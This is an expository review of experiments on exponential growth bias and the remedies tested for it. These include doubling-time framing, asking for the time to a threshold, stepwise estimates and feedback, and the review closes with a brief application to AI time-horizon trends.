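# Correcting the underestimation of exponential growth, and what the remedies offer for communicating AI trends

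## What exponential growth bias is and how it is measured

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage per period. Savings at compound interest, unpaid debts, bacterial cultures and many epidemics in their early stages grow this way. People who estimate the future value of such a quantity without a calculator mostly guess too low, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Psychologists began to study the error in the 1970s. Economists took it up in 2009, when Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked it to household borrowing and saving, and the Covid-19 pandemic prompted further experiments. Much of the later work concerns remedies, such as stating the growth differently, using other graphs, teaching people about it or giving them calculators. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same difficulty, because researchers often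 summarise it in trends that double every so many months. It also raises a further difficulty, because nobody knows how long such a trend will hold.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its current size. If it starts at k and grows at rate r per period, it reaches k(1 + r)^t after t periods. Linear growth adds the same amount every period. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, contrast an author who adds five pages a day to a manuscript (5, 10, 15) with a culture of microorganisms that split in two every three seconds (1, 2, 4, 8). Polynomial growth lies between the two. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by larger and larger steps, but each step is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before. An exponential curve eventually overtakes any polynomial, but it often looks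 slower at the start, which is partly why people underestimate it.

A quantity that grows at rate r per period doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) periods, which is its doubling time. At 10% per period that is about 7.3 periods, and at 26% almost exactly 3. For small rates, 70 divided by the percentage is a close approximation. Conversely, a doubling time of d periods means a growth rate of 2^(1/d) − 1 per period. The growth rate and the doubling time carry the same information, but *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found much less bias among students who read about an epidemic in doubling times rather than growth rates.

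### The early experiments

In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the experiment that later authors treat as the starting point of research on this bias. Participants saw an index of air pollution for five consecutive years, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and some had to predict the index five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer was 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

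Wagenaar and Sagaria described these answers with a model in which people register only a fraction β of the exponent. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put that fraction at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. A person with β = 0.20 and no other distortion would continue the pollution series to about 403. That is a worse estimate than a straight line, which would reach 613 by repeating the last yearly step of 93.

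Timmers and Wagenaar then tested falling series, since many growing quantities can be restated as shrinking ones. As the crime rate rises, for example, the average time between two crimes falls. They showed falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each, and asked one group for the value in 1980 and the other for the year in which the series would reach a given level. The best quarter of the first group predicted correctly, and the median β lay between 0.54 and 0.65. The second group did better still. The right year was always 1980, and even the answers at the third quartile were 1980, 1982 and 1982. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that this is because a falling series begins with its large numbers and cannot go below zero, so the right answer lies in a narrow range that the participant can already see. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having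 more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers reported that longer series did not improve predictions. They concluded that people correctly applied a constant growth factor but chose one that was too small.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and complains that researchers cite it more and more anyway, repeating its errors over decades. Given that critique, the 90% and the 0.20 are poor evidence of how large the bias is. The improvement with falling series is also harder to estimate, because Timmers and Wagenaar took their figures for rising series from the 1975 study and did not test rising series again. The evidence that the bias exists is much broader. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, listed several studies that found gross underestimation, and later experiments with stated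 interest rates or infection rates found it using quite different methods.

### Three models of a biased guess

Researchers have proposed several formulas for what a biased person believes. Schonger and Sele call them "as-if" models because they are meant to reproduce people's answers without explaining the thinking behind them. For example, a quantity of 100 that grows by 10% per period for 20 periods reaches 673. Someone who ignores compounding adds 10 each period and arrives at 300.

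In Wagenaar and Sagaria's damped-exponent model, written in Schonger and Sele's notation, a person estimates m × k(1 + r)^(βt). The fraction β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the exponent, while the multiplier m, which is 1 or more, raises the whole estimate. (Timmers and Wagenaar's version applies the multiplier again in every period, so the two versions agree when m is 1.) Stango and Zinman use the special case without the multiplier, k(1 + r)^(βt). With β = 0.8, a person estimating how much 100 grows in 20 periods at 10% in effect compounds for only 16 periods and guesses 459. This is equivalent to compounding correctly for all 20 periods, but at 7.9% instead of 10%.

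The third model, from Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2015), mixes linear and exponential growth. It appears in two versions. Schonger and Sele present it as a weighted average of the true value and the linear value, with weight α on the true value, so α = 0.5 gives 486. In Levy and Tasoff's own equation, a share α of the interest rate compounds and the rest accrues as simple interest. With α = 0.5, the quantity compounds at 5% and gains another 5 per period, which gives 365. Both versions give the true value at α = 1 and the linear value at α = 0, but the same α in between represents considerably more bias in Levy and Tasoff's version.

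| Belief about 100 growing 10% per period | After 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 673 | 4,526 |
| No compounding | 300 | 500 |
| Damped exponent, β = 0.8 | 459 | 2,111 |
| Damped exponent, β = 0.2 | 146 | 214 |
| Equal mix of true and linear values | 486 | 2,513 |
| Levy and Tasoff's equation, α = 0.5 | 365 | 904 |

At 20 periods the damped exponent and the equal mix are hard to tell apart. Over longer spans, the equal mix never falls below half of the true value, while the damped exponent falls to an ever smaller fraction of it. An experiment with one short horizon is therefore a poor guide to how wrong people will be over a long one.

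Levy and Tasoff have evidence against the damped exponent. It implies that people err even after a single period, when there is nothing yet to compound (107.9 in the example, where the answer is 110), but three-quarters of their participants got such questions exactly right. It also cannot describe people who neglect compounding altogether, who made up about a third of the sample. The sample was representative of the United States. Participants answered ten online questions about the value of assets, were paid for accuracy, and could use a calculator or get help from a friend. The median α was still 0.6, and 96% of people had an α below 1, so the bias occurs even when people are free to calculate.

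Straight-line extrapolation does not describe people's guesses in general either. Timmers and Wagenaar point out that extending their falling series in a straight line would have exaggerated the fall, and their students mostly did not exaggerate it. This bears on an older dispute about how people extrapolate. Gregory Jones had argued in 1977 that people fit a low-order polynomial to the numbers they see, while Keren, following Wagenaar, assumed that people recognise the series as exponential but get its parameters wrong. Stango and Zinman's definition of the bias, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", already assumes one account of the error, and it fits badly with a guess of 146 in the example, which is far below the straight line. The broader definition, underestimation of a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, covers both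 straight-line guesses and lower ones.

The models also imply that people underestimate the benefit of slowing growth, an error researchers call mitigation bias. If the growth rate in the example drops from 10% to 5%, the quantity reaches 265 and the saving is 408. Someone who projected both rates as straight lines would put the saving at only 100. People underestimate the saving even more than their own growth forecasts imply. In Schonger and Sele's earlier analysis of the epidemic experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), most students who were asked the mitigation question first put the saving below the difference between their own two forecasts.

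### What the studies count

Whether a remedy seems to work depends on how error is measured, and the experiments use several measures. The simplest is the share of people whose answer is below the true value. Schonger and Sele told 116 students that 974 people had an infectious disease and that the number grew by 9% a day. After 30 days, 12,923 people would have it, and 65% of the students guessed lower. With growth of 26% a day, the true number was 999,253, and 90% guessed lower. The gap between the two problems is much larger when error is measured by the median answer, which was 5,000 in the slow epidemic (39% of the true number) and 15,000 in the fast one (1.5%).

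The share has a worse defect for judging remedies, because it does not penalise answers that are too high. A treatment that led everybody to guess absurdly high would bring the share down to zero and count as a complete success. When students in the same experiment read that the slow epidemic doubled every 8 days, only 41% guessed too low, but the median answer was 15,000, somewhat above the true 13,105.

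The median answer shows how far off the middle participant is and in which direction. Unlike the mean, it is not distorted when one participant answers a billion, but it does not show how spread out the answers are. If five people are given the example of 100 growing to 673 and answer 300, 300, 673, 2,000 and 5,000, the median is exactly right even though four of the five are badly wrong. The median alone therefore cannot show whether a remedy brought the answers closer to the correct value or merely raised them together until the middle one matched it.

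Other studies report a mean error scaled by the true growth. In the example the true growth is 573, so a guess of 300 misses the correct answer of 673 by 373, or 65% of the growth. This scaling makes fast- and slow-growth problems comparable, but the mean can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one person answers 300 and another answers 1,046, their mean error is zero. A single very high guess can also offset many low ones, because hardly anyone expects a growing quantity to shrink, which limits how low guesses go, while high guesses have no limit. If nine people answer 300 and one answers 4,030, the mean error is again zero. The mean absolute error would reveal such cases but does not show whether people guessed high or low, so a careful study reports both measures.

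An average can also hide a pattern over time. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7% on average, but their daily figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as one would expect if they drew a nearly straight line through a curve. Averaging the errors in the daily figures would have hidden part of the bias, because the overestimates would have offset some of the underestimates.

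Finally, a study can fit one of the belief models to each person's answers and report the parameter, as Levy and Tasoff do with α. This method uses several answers at once and separates neglect of compounding from some other mistakes, though how well it does so depends on the model and the questions. Levy and Tasoff find considerable measurement error in α. On their questions about accounts with regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the total deposited. These people had made a mistake in addition, but a less careful study would have attributed the whole shortfall to exponential growth bias.

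Experiments measure the bias in so many ways that their results can't be combined into a single figure. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) planned a systematic review of the studies on epidemics and judged a statistical meta-analysis inappropriate because methods and outcomes varied too much. Their search of five databases returned 365 separate records, from which about a dozen studies qualified, nearly all of them experiments. They planned a narrative synthesis instead, to be submitted to a journal in June 2023. The planned review leaves out savings and debt, where some of the longest-running tests of remedies took place.

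### Failing to compound and misjudging the trend

People can underestimate a growing quantity because they know the growth rate but fail to compound it, or because they misjudge whether the growth is exponential or how long it will last. Most of the experiments test only the failure to compound. Schonger and Sele state the daily rate, so participants have nothing to infer. Wagenaar's participants had to work out the rate from a series, but the instructions for the falling series told them to assume that nothing would stop the trend.

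Outside the laboratory, nobody gives that assurance. Teichman and Zamir note that people often dispute whether a process is exponential or, say, polynomial, and that exponential growth in a closed system stops or bends into an S-shape, as when a virus runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele add that most or all of the usual examples reach some limit, so a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, may describe them better over the long run. A low guess is therefore not always a sign of bias. A participant who hears of an epidemic growing by 26% a day and answers far below a million may have failed to compound, or may expect people to start staying at home, and the scoring does not distinguish between the two.

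Even data without noise can fit more than one curve. The five pollution figures from 1975 look exponential, and an exponential curve gives 22,026 for the target year. But a fourth-degree polynomial passes through the same five figures exactly and reaches only 4,353. The figures alone don't rule out the polynomial; people prefer the exponential because it is simpler or because they know something about the process. Noise in real data makes the choice harder. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that some of the underestimation came from mistaking a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, an error that better arithmetic would not correct.

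Both mistakes matter for AI, and they call for different help. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In an invented example, the time horizon is one hour and doubles every six months. A reader who adds an hour every six months expects a time horizon of 5 hours after two years, but compounding gives 16. Presenting the figures better might well close that gap. But if the doubling time turns out to be a year, the time horizon will be 4 hours, and if it turns out to be three months, 256 hours. In the slow case, the reader who ignored compounding would be closer to the truth than the one who compounded correctly. In the fast case, both would be far too low.

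## Framing experiments: doubling times and time to a threshold

Restating a growth rate as a doubling time is one of the simplest remedies for exponential growth bias, because it adds no information. In time-to-threshold framing, which is nearly as simple, people estimate when a quantity will reach a given level instead of how large it will be on a given date. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested the two changes separately and together in March 2020.

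### Four versions of one epidemic

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an online experiment run on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. The 459 participants were non-STEM students at Swiss universities. They read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day, doubling every 3 days. Measures such as hand-washing and distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day, so that cases would double every 8 days.

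Every student answered three questions in random order, about the fast epidemic, the slow epidemic, and how much the measures would gain. Each student received one of four versions at random. Half of the students read growth rates and half read doubling times. Within each half, some estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the others estimated the number of days until the country had 1 million cases. The answer box accepted any number in any unit to avoid hinting at the right magnitude, and the instructions asked students not to use calculators. Guessing too few cases or too many days counted as exponential growth bias.

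| Version | Fast epidemic: biased answers | Fast: median (correct) | Slow epidemic: biased answers | Slow: median (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, cases | 90% | 15,000 (999,253) | 65% | 5,000 (12,923) |
| Doubling time, cases | 67% | 256,000 (997,376) | 41% | 15,000 (13,105) |
| Growth rate, days | 42% | 30 (30) | 54% | 90 (80) |
| Doubling time, days | 21% | 30 (30) | 28% | 80 (80) |

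Both changes helped a great deal for the fast epidemic. Using doubling times alone lowered the share of biased answers by 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). Using the question about time by itself lowered it by 48 points (37 to 59), and combining the two lowered it by 70 (61 to 79). The intervals are wide because each group had fewer than 120 students, but none comes near zero.

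The ranking was different in the slow epidemic, where doubling times lowered the share by 23 points and asking about time lowered it by only 11, with an interval for the latter that just includes zero. Schonger and Sele conclude that asking about time is the more effective of the two changes, but their figures support this only for fast growth. Combining the two changes worked best in both epidemics.

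### Why counting doublings is easy

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so 974 cases need almost exactly ten doublings to reach a million. A student asked how long this takes has to count the ten doublings and multiply by the doubling time, which gives 30 days if cases double every 3 days and 80 days if they double every 8. A student asked to estimate the cases after 30 days has to divide 30 by 3 and then double 974 ten times mentally. The median answer of 256,000 is 1,000 doubled eight times, so some students may well have doubled correctly but stopped too soon. Missing two doublings makes the estimate of cases three-quarters too low, whereas the same mistake in the question about time would give 24 days instead of 30.

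The answers about the slow epidemic support the same conclusion. Schonger and Sele's preprint, *How to better communicate exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), reports a first quartile of 8,000 and a median of 15,000. Cases that double every 8 days go through 3.75 doublings in 30 days. Starting from 974 cases, three doublings give 7,792 and four give 15,584, so students who rounded the number of doublings down or up would have arrived close to these answers. If that is what they did, the slight overestimate at the median does not reflect a misunderstanding of exponential growth.

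Counting doublings cannot explain why students who were given growth rates and asked to estimate days had good median answers, since few people can convert 26% a day into a doubling time in their heads. These students may have reasoned by proportion. The time to a threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate. The slow rate is about a third of the fast one, and the slow epidemic takes 2.7 times as long. The median answers, 30 and 90 days, differ by a factor of 3. A student who guessed a month for the fast epidemic and tripled it for the slow one would have done well on both questions.

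People also seem less inclined to extrapolate in a straight line when the answer is a date. If the country kept adding 253 cases a day, as it did on the first day, it would take almost 11 years to reach a million, and fewer than one student in a hundred gave an answer that long. But of the students who estimated cases from the growth rate, at least a quarter guessed no more than the straight-line figure of 8,571 after 30 days. People know that an epidemic takes weeks or months, not a decade, but they have no similar sense of whether it will produce ten thousand cases or a million. Timmers and Wagenaar gave a similar explanation for the good predictions with falling series, where the right answer also lay in a narrow range. This suggests that asking about time will help less when people have no idea of the time scale.

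Some researchers suspect a deeper reason. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, describes some Amazonian villagers who space numbers by their ratios, so that 4 and 8 lie as far apart as 1 and 2. American kindergarten children do the same but stop by second grade. Schonger and Sele cite similar evidence but add that it need not make logarithmic problems, such as estimating the time to a threshold, intuitive. Their experiment can't settle the matter. It also used only one threshold, ten doublings away, which made the mental arithmetic easier. With a threshold of 100,000 cases, the fast epidemic would need 6.7 doublings, which are harder to work out mentally.

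### How much the measures gain

The third question, on how many cases the measures would avoid, tested for mitigation bias. The correct answer was about 985,000 of the million cases, or nearly 99%. Students who read growth rates gave a median of 8,600, and 94% of them guessed too low. With doubling times, the median rose nearly tenfold to 82,000, but this was still only a twelfth of the correct answer, and 87% of students guessed too low.

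Part of the error comes from the bias in the growth forecasts, since someone who expects only 15,000 cases cannot believe that the measures would avoid a million. But the forecasts do not explain all of it. Of the students who were asked the mitigation question first, 66% in the growth-rate group and 76% in the doubling-time group thought the measures would avoid fewer cases than their own forecasts implied. In a later regression on the same data, Schonger and Sele estimated that for each additional case of difference between a student's own forecasts, the number of cases the student said would be avoided rose by only 0.37 with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. A few students with very high forecasts strongly influence such a regression, so the percentages above are firmer evidence.

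When students had already made the two forecasts, the same coefficients were 0.69 and 0.81. Nobody had told them that the saving was the difference between the forecasts, but many evidently worked it out. This suggests that people may judge the gain better if they first estimate the outcome with and without the measures, a simple aid that Schonger and Sele do not discuss at length.

People face a similar problem when they compare two investments that grow at different rates. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked business students at a German university 14 questions about household finance and analysed the answers of 76 of them. Without a calculator, 11% of the answers about a single growing sum came within 10% of the correct value. For questions that required adding or subtracting two such sums, such as the advantage of stocks over bonds, the share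 was 5%. With a calculator, the shares rose to 89% and 87%. These students had learned compound interest in their first year, and the difficulty that a second growing sum added for them was almost entirely arithmetic. The Swiss students may have had more trouble seeing what to calculate.

In the versions that asked about time, the measures gain about 50 days, because each of the ten doublings takes 5 days longer. Students who read doubling times gave a median answer of 50 days, and 36% guessed too low. Those who read growth rates gave a median of 60 days, and 44% guessed too low.

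The drop in mitigation bias, from 94% to 44% with growth rates and from 87% to 36% with doubling times, is less impressive than it looks. A person who underestimates the growth expects both epidemics to reach a million cases later than they would. If both dates are too late by the same proportion, the gap between them is too long by that proportion. Exponential growth bias therefore makes people underestimate the cases avoided but overestimate the days gained. The median answers in the growth-rate group fit this pattern, at 90 days instead of 80 for the slow epidemic and 60 days gained instead of 50. Somebody who misjudged the growth badly could therefore appear free of mitigation bias when asked about time. The doubling-time group is better evidence of understanding, since its median answers were correct for both epidemics and for the days gained.

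### Whether the bias disappears

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* concludes that doubling times combined with a question about time "fully eliminates" mitigation bias. This is true for the median student, but the quartiles show how far other students' answers were from unbiased.

| Question (correct answer) | Format | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
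|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to 1 million, fast (30) | Growth rate | 14 | 30 | 60 |
| | Doubling time | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to 1 million, slow (80) | Growth rate | 35 | 90 | 172.5 |
| | Doubling time | 50 | 80 | 88 |
| Days gained (50) | Growth rate | 28 | 60 | 120 |
| | Doubling time | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Even in the best version, half of the students were off by 20 days or more when estimating the number of days gained. A quarter of the students expected the fast epidemic to reach a million cases within 20 days, when it would have reached about 99,000. Only 21% underestimated its speed, fewer than overestimated it, so the usual bias had slightly reversed. For the slow epidemic, a quarter expected a million cases by day 50, when there would have been about 74,000.

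Such errors look small in days but are large in cases. In the growth-rate version, a guess of 60 days for the fast epidemic is only twice the correct answer, but at 26% daily growth there would be a billion cases by then. A guess of 14 days is about half the correct answer, when the country would have about 25,000 cases. The median guess in this group was still exactly right, because guesses that were too high balanced those that were too low. Doubling times narrowed the spread of guesses considerably, which may be their main benefit in the questions about time.

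Overestimation was rarer when students estimated the number of cases. With doubling times, the third quartile for the fast epidemic was 1 million, so most errors were still underestimates. For the slow epidemic, a majority guessed too high, but mostly not by much, since the third quartile was 20,000 and the correct answer was 13,105.

Each student saw only one version, so it is unknown whether people who correctly name the day on which cases reach a million would then give a better estimate of the cases on some other day. A hospital manager who needs to know how many patients to expect on 1 May would benefit only if the understanding carried over in this way.

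### Awareness of the bias

At the end of the experiment, the students saw the question about the fast epidemic again and had to say how most of the others had answered it. Among those who had estimated cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought the others had guessed too low. In these groups, 90% and 67% respectively had guessed too low themselves, so at least 73% and 58% must have made the same mistake they expected of others.

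This awareness was not very precise. In both versions about time, 66% of the students thought that most others had named too long a period, but only 42% and 21% had. The students seem to have known that people underestimate exponential growth, but not when. They were also judging others, which is easier than doubting oneself. Cordes and colleagues asked participants to judge their own answers, and based part of their pay on how accurate those judgments were. On average, participants put their chance of being within 10% of the correct value at 37%, but only 8% of their answers were that close.

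Schonger and Sele infer that teaching people about the bias is not enough. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not teach or warn anyone about the bias, or let students revise their answers after thinking about it. Their figures do show that a general suspicion of the error did not remove the error, even at the height of public discussion about exponential growth.

### Money, delay and behaviour

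Every student received 10 Swiss francs regardless of accuracy, so they had no reason to cheat with a calculator but also little reason to think hard. Other experiments suggest that paying for accuracy would not have changed much. Cordes and colleagues paid up to 15 euros for an accurate answer, and without a calculator the median estimate of a future value was still 54% too low. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) ran four experiments on economic growth, reported in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, and found that incentives had no effect on accuracy. Experts did better than laypeople, but they also clearly underestimated growth at rates above 1%.

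The lack of any later test is a more serious gap. The students answered once, with the helpful wording in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Someone who has learned nothing from the doubling-time version may go back to guessing 15,000 the next time a newspaper gives a percentage. An agency can avoid this problem by printing doubling times in every bulletin, but then the effect depends on the agency doing so.

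Schonger and Sele also did not measure whether better estimates made anyone keep more distance or support closing shops. A conference poster by Khan, Mukherjee and Levine (2022), *Finding Effective Communication Formats to Correct the Exponential Growth Bias*, examined this link in 300 participants and reported that people who understood exponential growth better were more likely to follow such measures. This correlation could arise because understanding changes behaviour, or because careful people are more likely both to understand exponential growth and to follow the measures.

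The question about time had little influence on Swiss communication in 2020. Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020) reported that the Federal Office of Public Health said little about the time that measures could gain. Schonger and Sele suspected that official messages had a limited direct effect and that press reports might matter more, but the media mostly gave case numbers.

Readers who are given only a growth rate can convert it to a doubling time themselves. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which is the earlier approximation with 72 in place of 70. At 9% a day the rule gives 8 days, which is almost exact. At 26% it gives 2.8 days instead of 3, which over 30 days leads to about 1.8 million cases instead of 1 million. An error in the doubling time causes a growing error in the projected quantity, so the rule is safer for estimating a date than a level.

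### Evidence from other subjects

Schonger and Sele expect their findings to apply to loans, pensions and environmental processes. Their experiment did not test these, but Timmers and Wagenaar's much older study asked about time using neutral number series. Students who saw falling series predicted the year better than the level. Of the 63 quartile answers about the year, 61 were earlier than the model fitted to the other group implied, which means they reflected a more accurate perception of the growth. But the correct year never varied, so this result rests on a single convenient target, like the million cases in the Swiss study.

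Timmers and Wagenaar's second experiment gives a reason not to rely on the question alone. They showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve that broke off before the edge of the figure, and asked which curve would reach its edge first. One curve started slowly and accelerated, as exponential growth does, and the other started steeply and flattened out. Both were drawn to arrive at the same moment, but in 67% of the judgements the students chose the curve that flattened out. This preference was strong for the most sharply bent curves and absent for the gentlest ones.

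These students were also asked only about time, yet they still expected accelerating growth to arrive later than it would. Unlike the Swiss students, they were given only a curve, without a rate or a doubling time. Together, the two results suggest that asking about time works best when people also receive a number they can count with.

Changing the scenario that the numbers describe improves estimates less. Christandl and Fetchenhauer's participants estimated growth slightly better when the task described a financial investment instead of an economy.

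### Thresholds that are capacity limits

Time-to-capacity framing replaces a round number of no particular consequence, such as a million cases, with a level at which something runs out, such as hospital beds. The classic illustration is a pond in which water lilies double every day and cover the surface on day 30. NSTA's *Exponential growth and doubling time*, a teaching text from the American science teachers' association, asks on which day the pond was half covered (day 29) and on which day people who love the pond would have noticed a problem. In a companion example, something that doubles every minute has filled its bottle at noon. Adding three bottles quadruples the space, but all four are full two minutes later.

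Raising a capacity limit adds a fixed number of doublings before the limit is reached, while slower growth lengthens every remaining doubling. This difference is often hard to see in a forecast of levels. In the Swiss scenario, raising the limit from 1 million to 4 million would add two doublings, a gain of 6 days, while the measures gain 50 days.

Real limits are harder to work with than ponds, because the quantity people watch is often not the one that runs out. *COVID-19*, a paper that models the load on intensive care, points out that patients arrive there some time after infections are reported, which can give the false impression that their number will cause no trouble. In an invented example, the delay is 9 days and infections double every 3 days. When the last bed fills, reported infections will have doubled three times since the patients in those beds fell ill, so eight times as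 many people may soon need one. A hospital that expects to be full in 15 days then has only 6 days to introduce measures that can still prevent the overflow.

A message about capacity should therefore give both the date on which the limit will be reached and the last date on which action would still help. The Swiss results make it plausible that people would estimate such dates better than numbers of patients. But an experiment with an arbitrary threshold of one million cannot show whether a limit with real consequences also makes people more accurate or only more alarmed.

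## Experiments with stepwise estimates, feedback and forecast ranges

Schonger and Sele changed the wording of the growth rate and of the question. Other researchers still asked for the number of cases but helped people estimate it. They warned participants about underestimating exponential growth, had them estimate in steps, showed them how far off they had been, or gave them a range from a statistical model. Several of these experiments also tested whether better estimates changed people's views on lockdowns or what they did with their money.

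### A warning and four intermediate steps

Both remedies in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* were very short. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each day from 17 to 23 March. Half of them first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly assume the virus spreads at a constant pace when it spreads faster every day, and that the number of patients in the United States was doubling every three days.

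People who had read the warning gave daily increases that grew more over the week than the control group's (p = 0.001), but still not as much as exponential growth requires. The experiment cannot show which part of the warning helped, because the control group received neither the admonition nor the doubling time. The doubling time probably mattered more, since someone who knows that cases double every three days can work out a whole week from one remembered figure, and suspecting the bias in others had not protected the Swiss students from it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that teaching people about exponential growth reduced the bias partly in some studies and hardly at all in others.

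The next experiment tested stepwise estimation, in which people reach a long-range estimate through several short ones. All participants read the current number of infections and the doubling time of three days. The control group directly estimated the number 15 days ahead. The others first estimated it for 3, 6, 9 and 12 days ahead, and their 15-day estimates were on average 173% higher than the control group's.

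The steps were as long as the doubling time, so participants only had to double the number five times. Without the steps, they had to count the doublings themselves. The experiment therefore favoured stepwise estimation. People who have to work out the growth from past figures, or whose steps do not match the doubling time, still have to multiply at every step.

### The German replication

In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the stepwise experiment in late November 2020 with 128 students in introductory political science courses in Germany, 124 of whom gave usable answers. They expected less bias than in the American sample because most of the students had recently left school, where mathematics was compulsory, and politicians had been talking about exponential growth for months.

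All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 three days later. They then estimated the number for 9 April without a calculator. The treatment group also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the four intermediate results. Its mean estimate was 142% higher than the control group's. The control group was about as biased as the Americans had been, despite the lessons and the news.

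This treatment was stronger than the American one because it told students which calculation to do. Jäckle and Ettensperger concede that the hint that growth was exponential, rather than the steps, may have raised the estimates, but they reply that practically everybody in Germany had heard by then that the virus spread exponentially. A student can have heard this many times, though, and still not think of doubling 50,000 five times. The American experiment is the better test of the steps because it gave both groups the doubling time.

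Jäckle and Ettensperger also found a problem in the American data. Forecasts of a growing number should spread out as the dates get further away, as the German forecasts did. In the American sample, the standard deviation stayed the same at every step because many participants had already given very high numbers for the first date. They think it plausible that 10–15% of the participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Such answers raise the mean and make a group look less biased than it is. The 173% figure is therefore doubtful, but the effect was nearly as large among the German students, who showed no such pattern, though they received a stronger hint.

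### Four remedies in one experiment

Banerjee and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, compared stepwise estimates, feedback and forecast ranges among 700 Mechanical Turk participants in India. All of them saw that an unnamed country had 338 reported cases on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10. The figures came from the United States, starting on 7 March 2020. Participants had to estimate the number on day 35, which Banerjee and Majumdar give as 556,676, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they came within 5%.

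The baseline group estimated the number for day 35 straight away. The other groups first estimated it for days 15, 20, 25 and 30. One of these groups received no feedback or forecast range. Two groups saw the actual number and their error after each estimate, either in figures or on a graph. Another group saw a forecast range before each estimate and read that it had a 90% chance of containing the actual number.

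| Group | Participants | Mean estimate for day 35 | Share of the growth missed | Error per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 | 33,325 | 0.94 | – |
| Steps | 137 | 118,844 | 0.77 | 1.48 |
| Steps, feedback in figures | 121 | 495,668 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Steps, feedback on a graph | 124 | 500,233 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Steps, forecast range | 121 | 480,460 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

The share of the growth missed is the shortfall on day 35 divided by the true increase since day 10. The error per step is the average, over the five steps, of the shortfall divided by the true increase in the previous five days. It can exceed 1 because people who receive no feedback carry their earlier errors forward.

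Stepwise estimation alone made the mean estimate 3.6 times as high as in the baseline group. That is a larger relative gain than in the American experiment, yet participants still missed 77% of the growth, so a large gain over a baseline group doesn't show that estimates are accurate. The mean estimate corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.9 at each step, while the actual number grew by a factor of 2.6 on average. Underestimating the growth factor by about a quarter at each of five steps produced an estimate of about a fifth of the true value.

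Another group of about 70 people went through the same steps with a neutral series, in which each number was 2.87 times the one before. Their estimates did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw cases of disease. So hopes for a vaccine or better government probably did not cause the low estimates for the epidemic.

### What feedback and forecast ranges eliminated

Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that feedback and forecast ranges eliminated the bias, because the average share of growth missed in these groups did not differ significantly from zero. In the abstract of the journal version, *Exponential growth bias in the prediction of COVID‐19 spread and economic expectation* (2023), they claim only a significant reduction compared with steps alone. The result is real, but these groups had an easier task than the baseline group.

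Participants who received feedback knew the actual number for day 30 when they estimated day 35, so they had to forecast only five days ahead, compared with 25 for the baseline group. If the number had grown by the same factor throughout, it would have been about 214,000 on day 30. Someone who repeated that figure for day 35 would have missed 62% of the growth since day 10, which is less than the group that estimated in steps without feedback missed.

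At each step, participants with feedback still missed more than a third of the next five days' growth on average, even though they had just seen the latest figure and their own last error. They kept underestimating, but their errors didn't accumulate because they could start each new estimate from the correct figure. Someone who reads the case numbers every week will be roughly right about next week but may still be badly wrong about the next two months.

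Extrapolating from the three figures that everyone saw at the start also gave the wrong answer. The number of cases had grown by a factor of 3.6 between day 5 and day 10. Continuing at that rate would have given 2.6 million cases on day 35, almost five times too many, because growth in the United States slowed. An accurate estimate therefore required both compounding and a good guess about when growth would slow. Nobody could have calculated the slowdown from the first three figures, but feedback revealed it as it happened.

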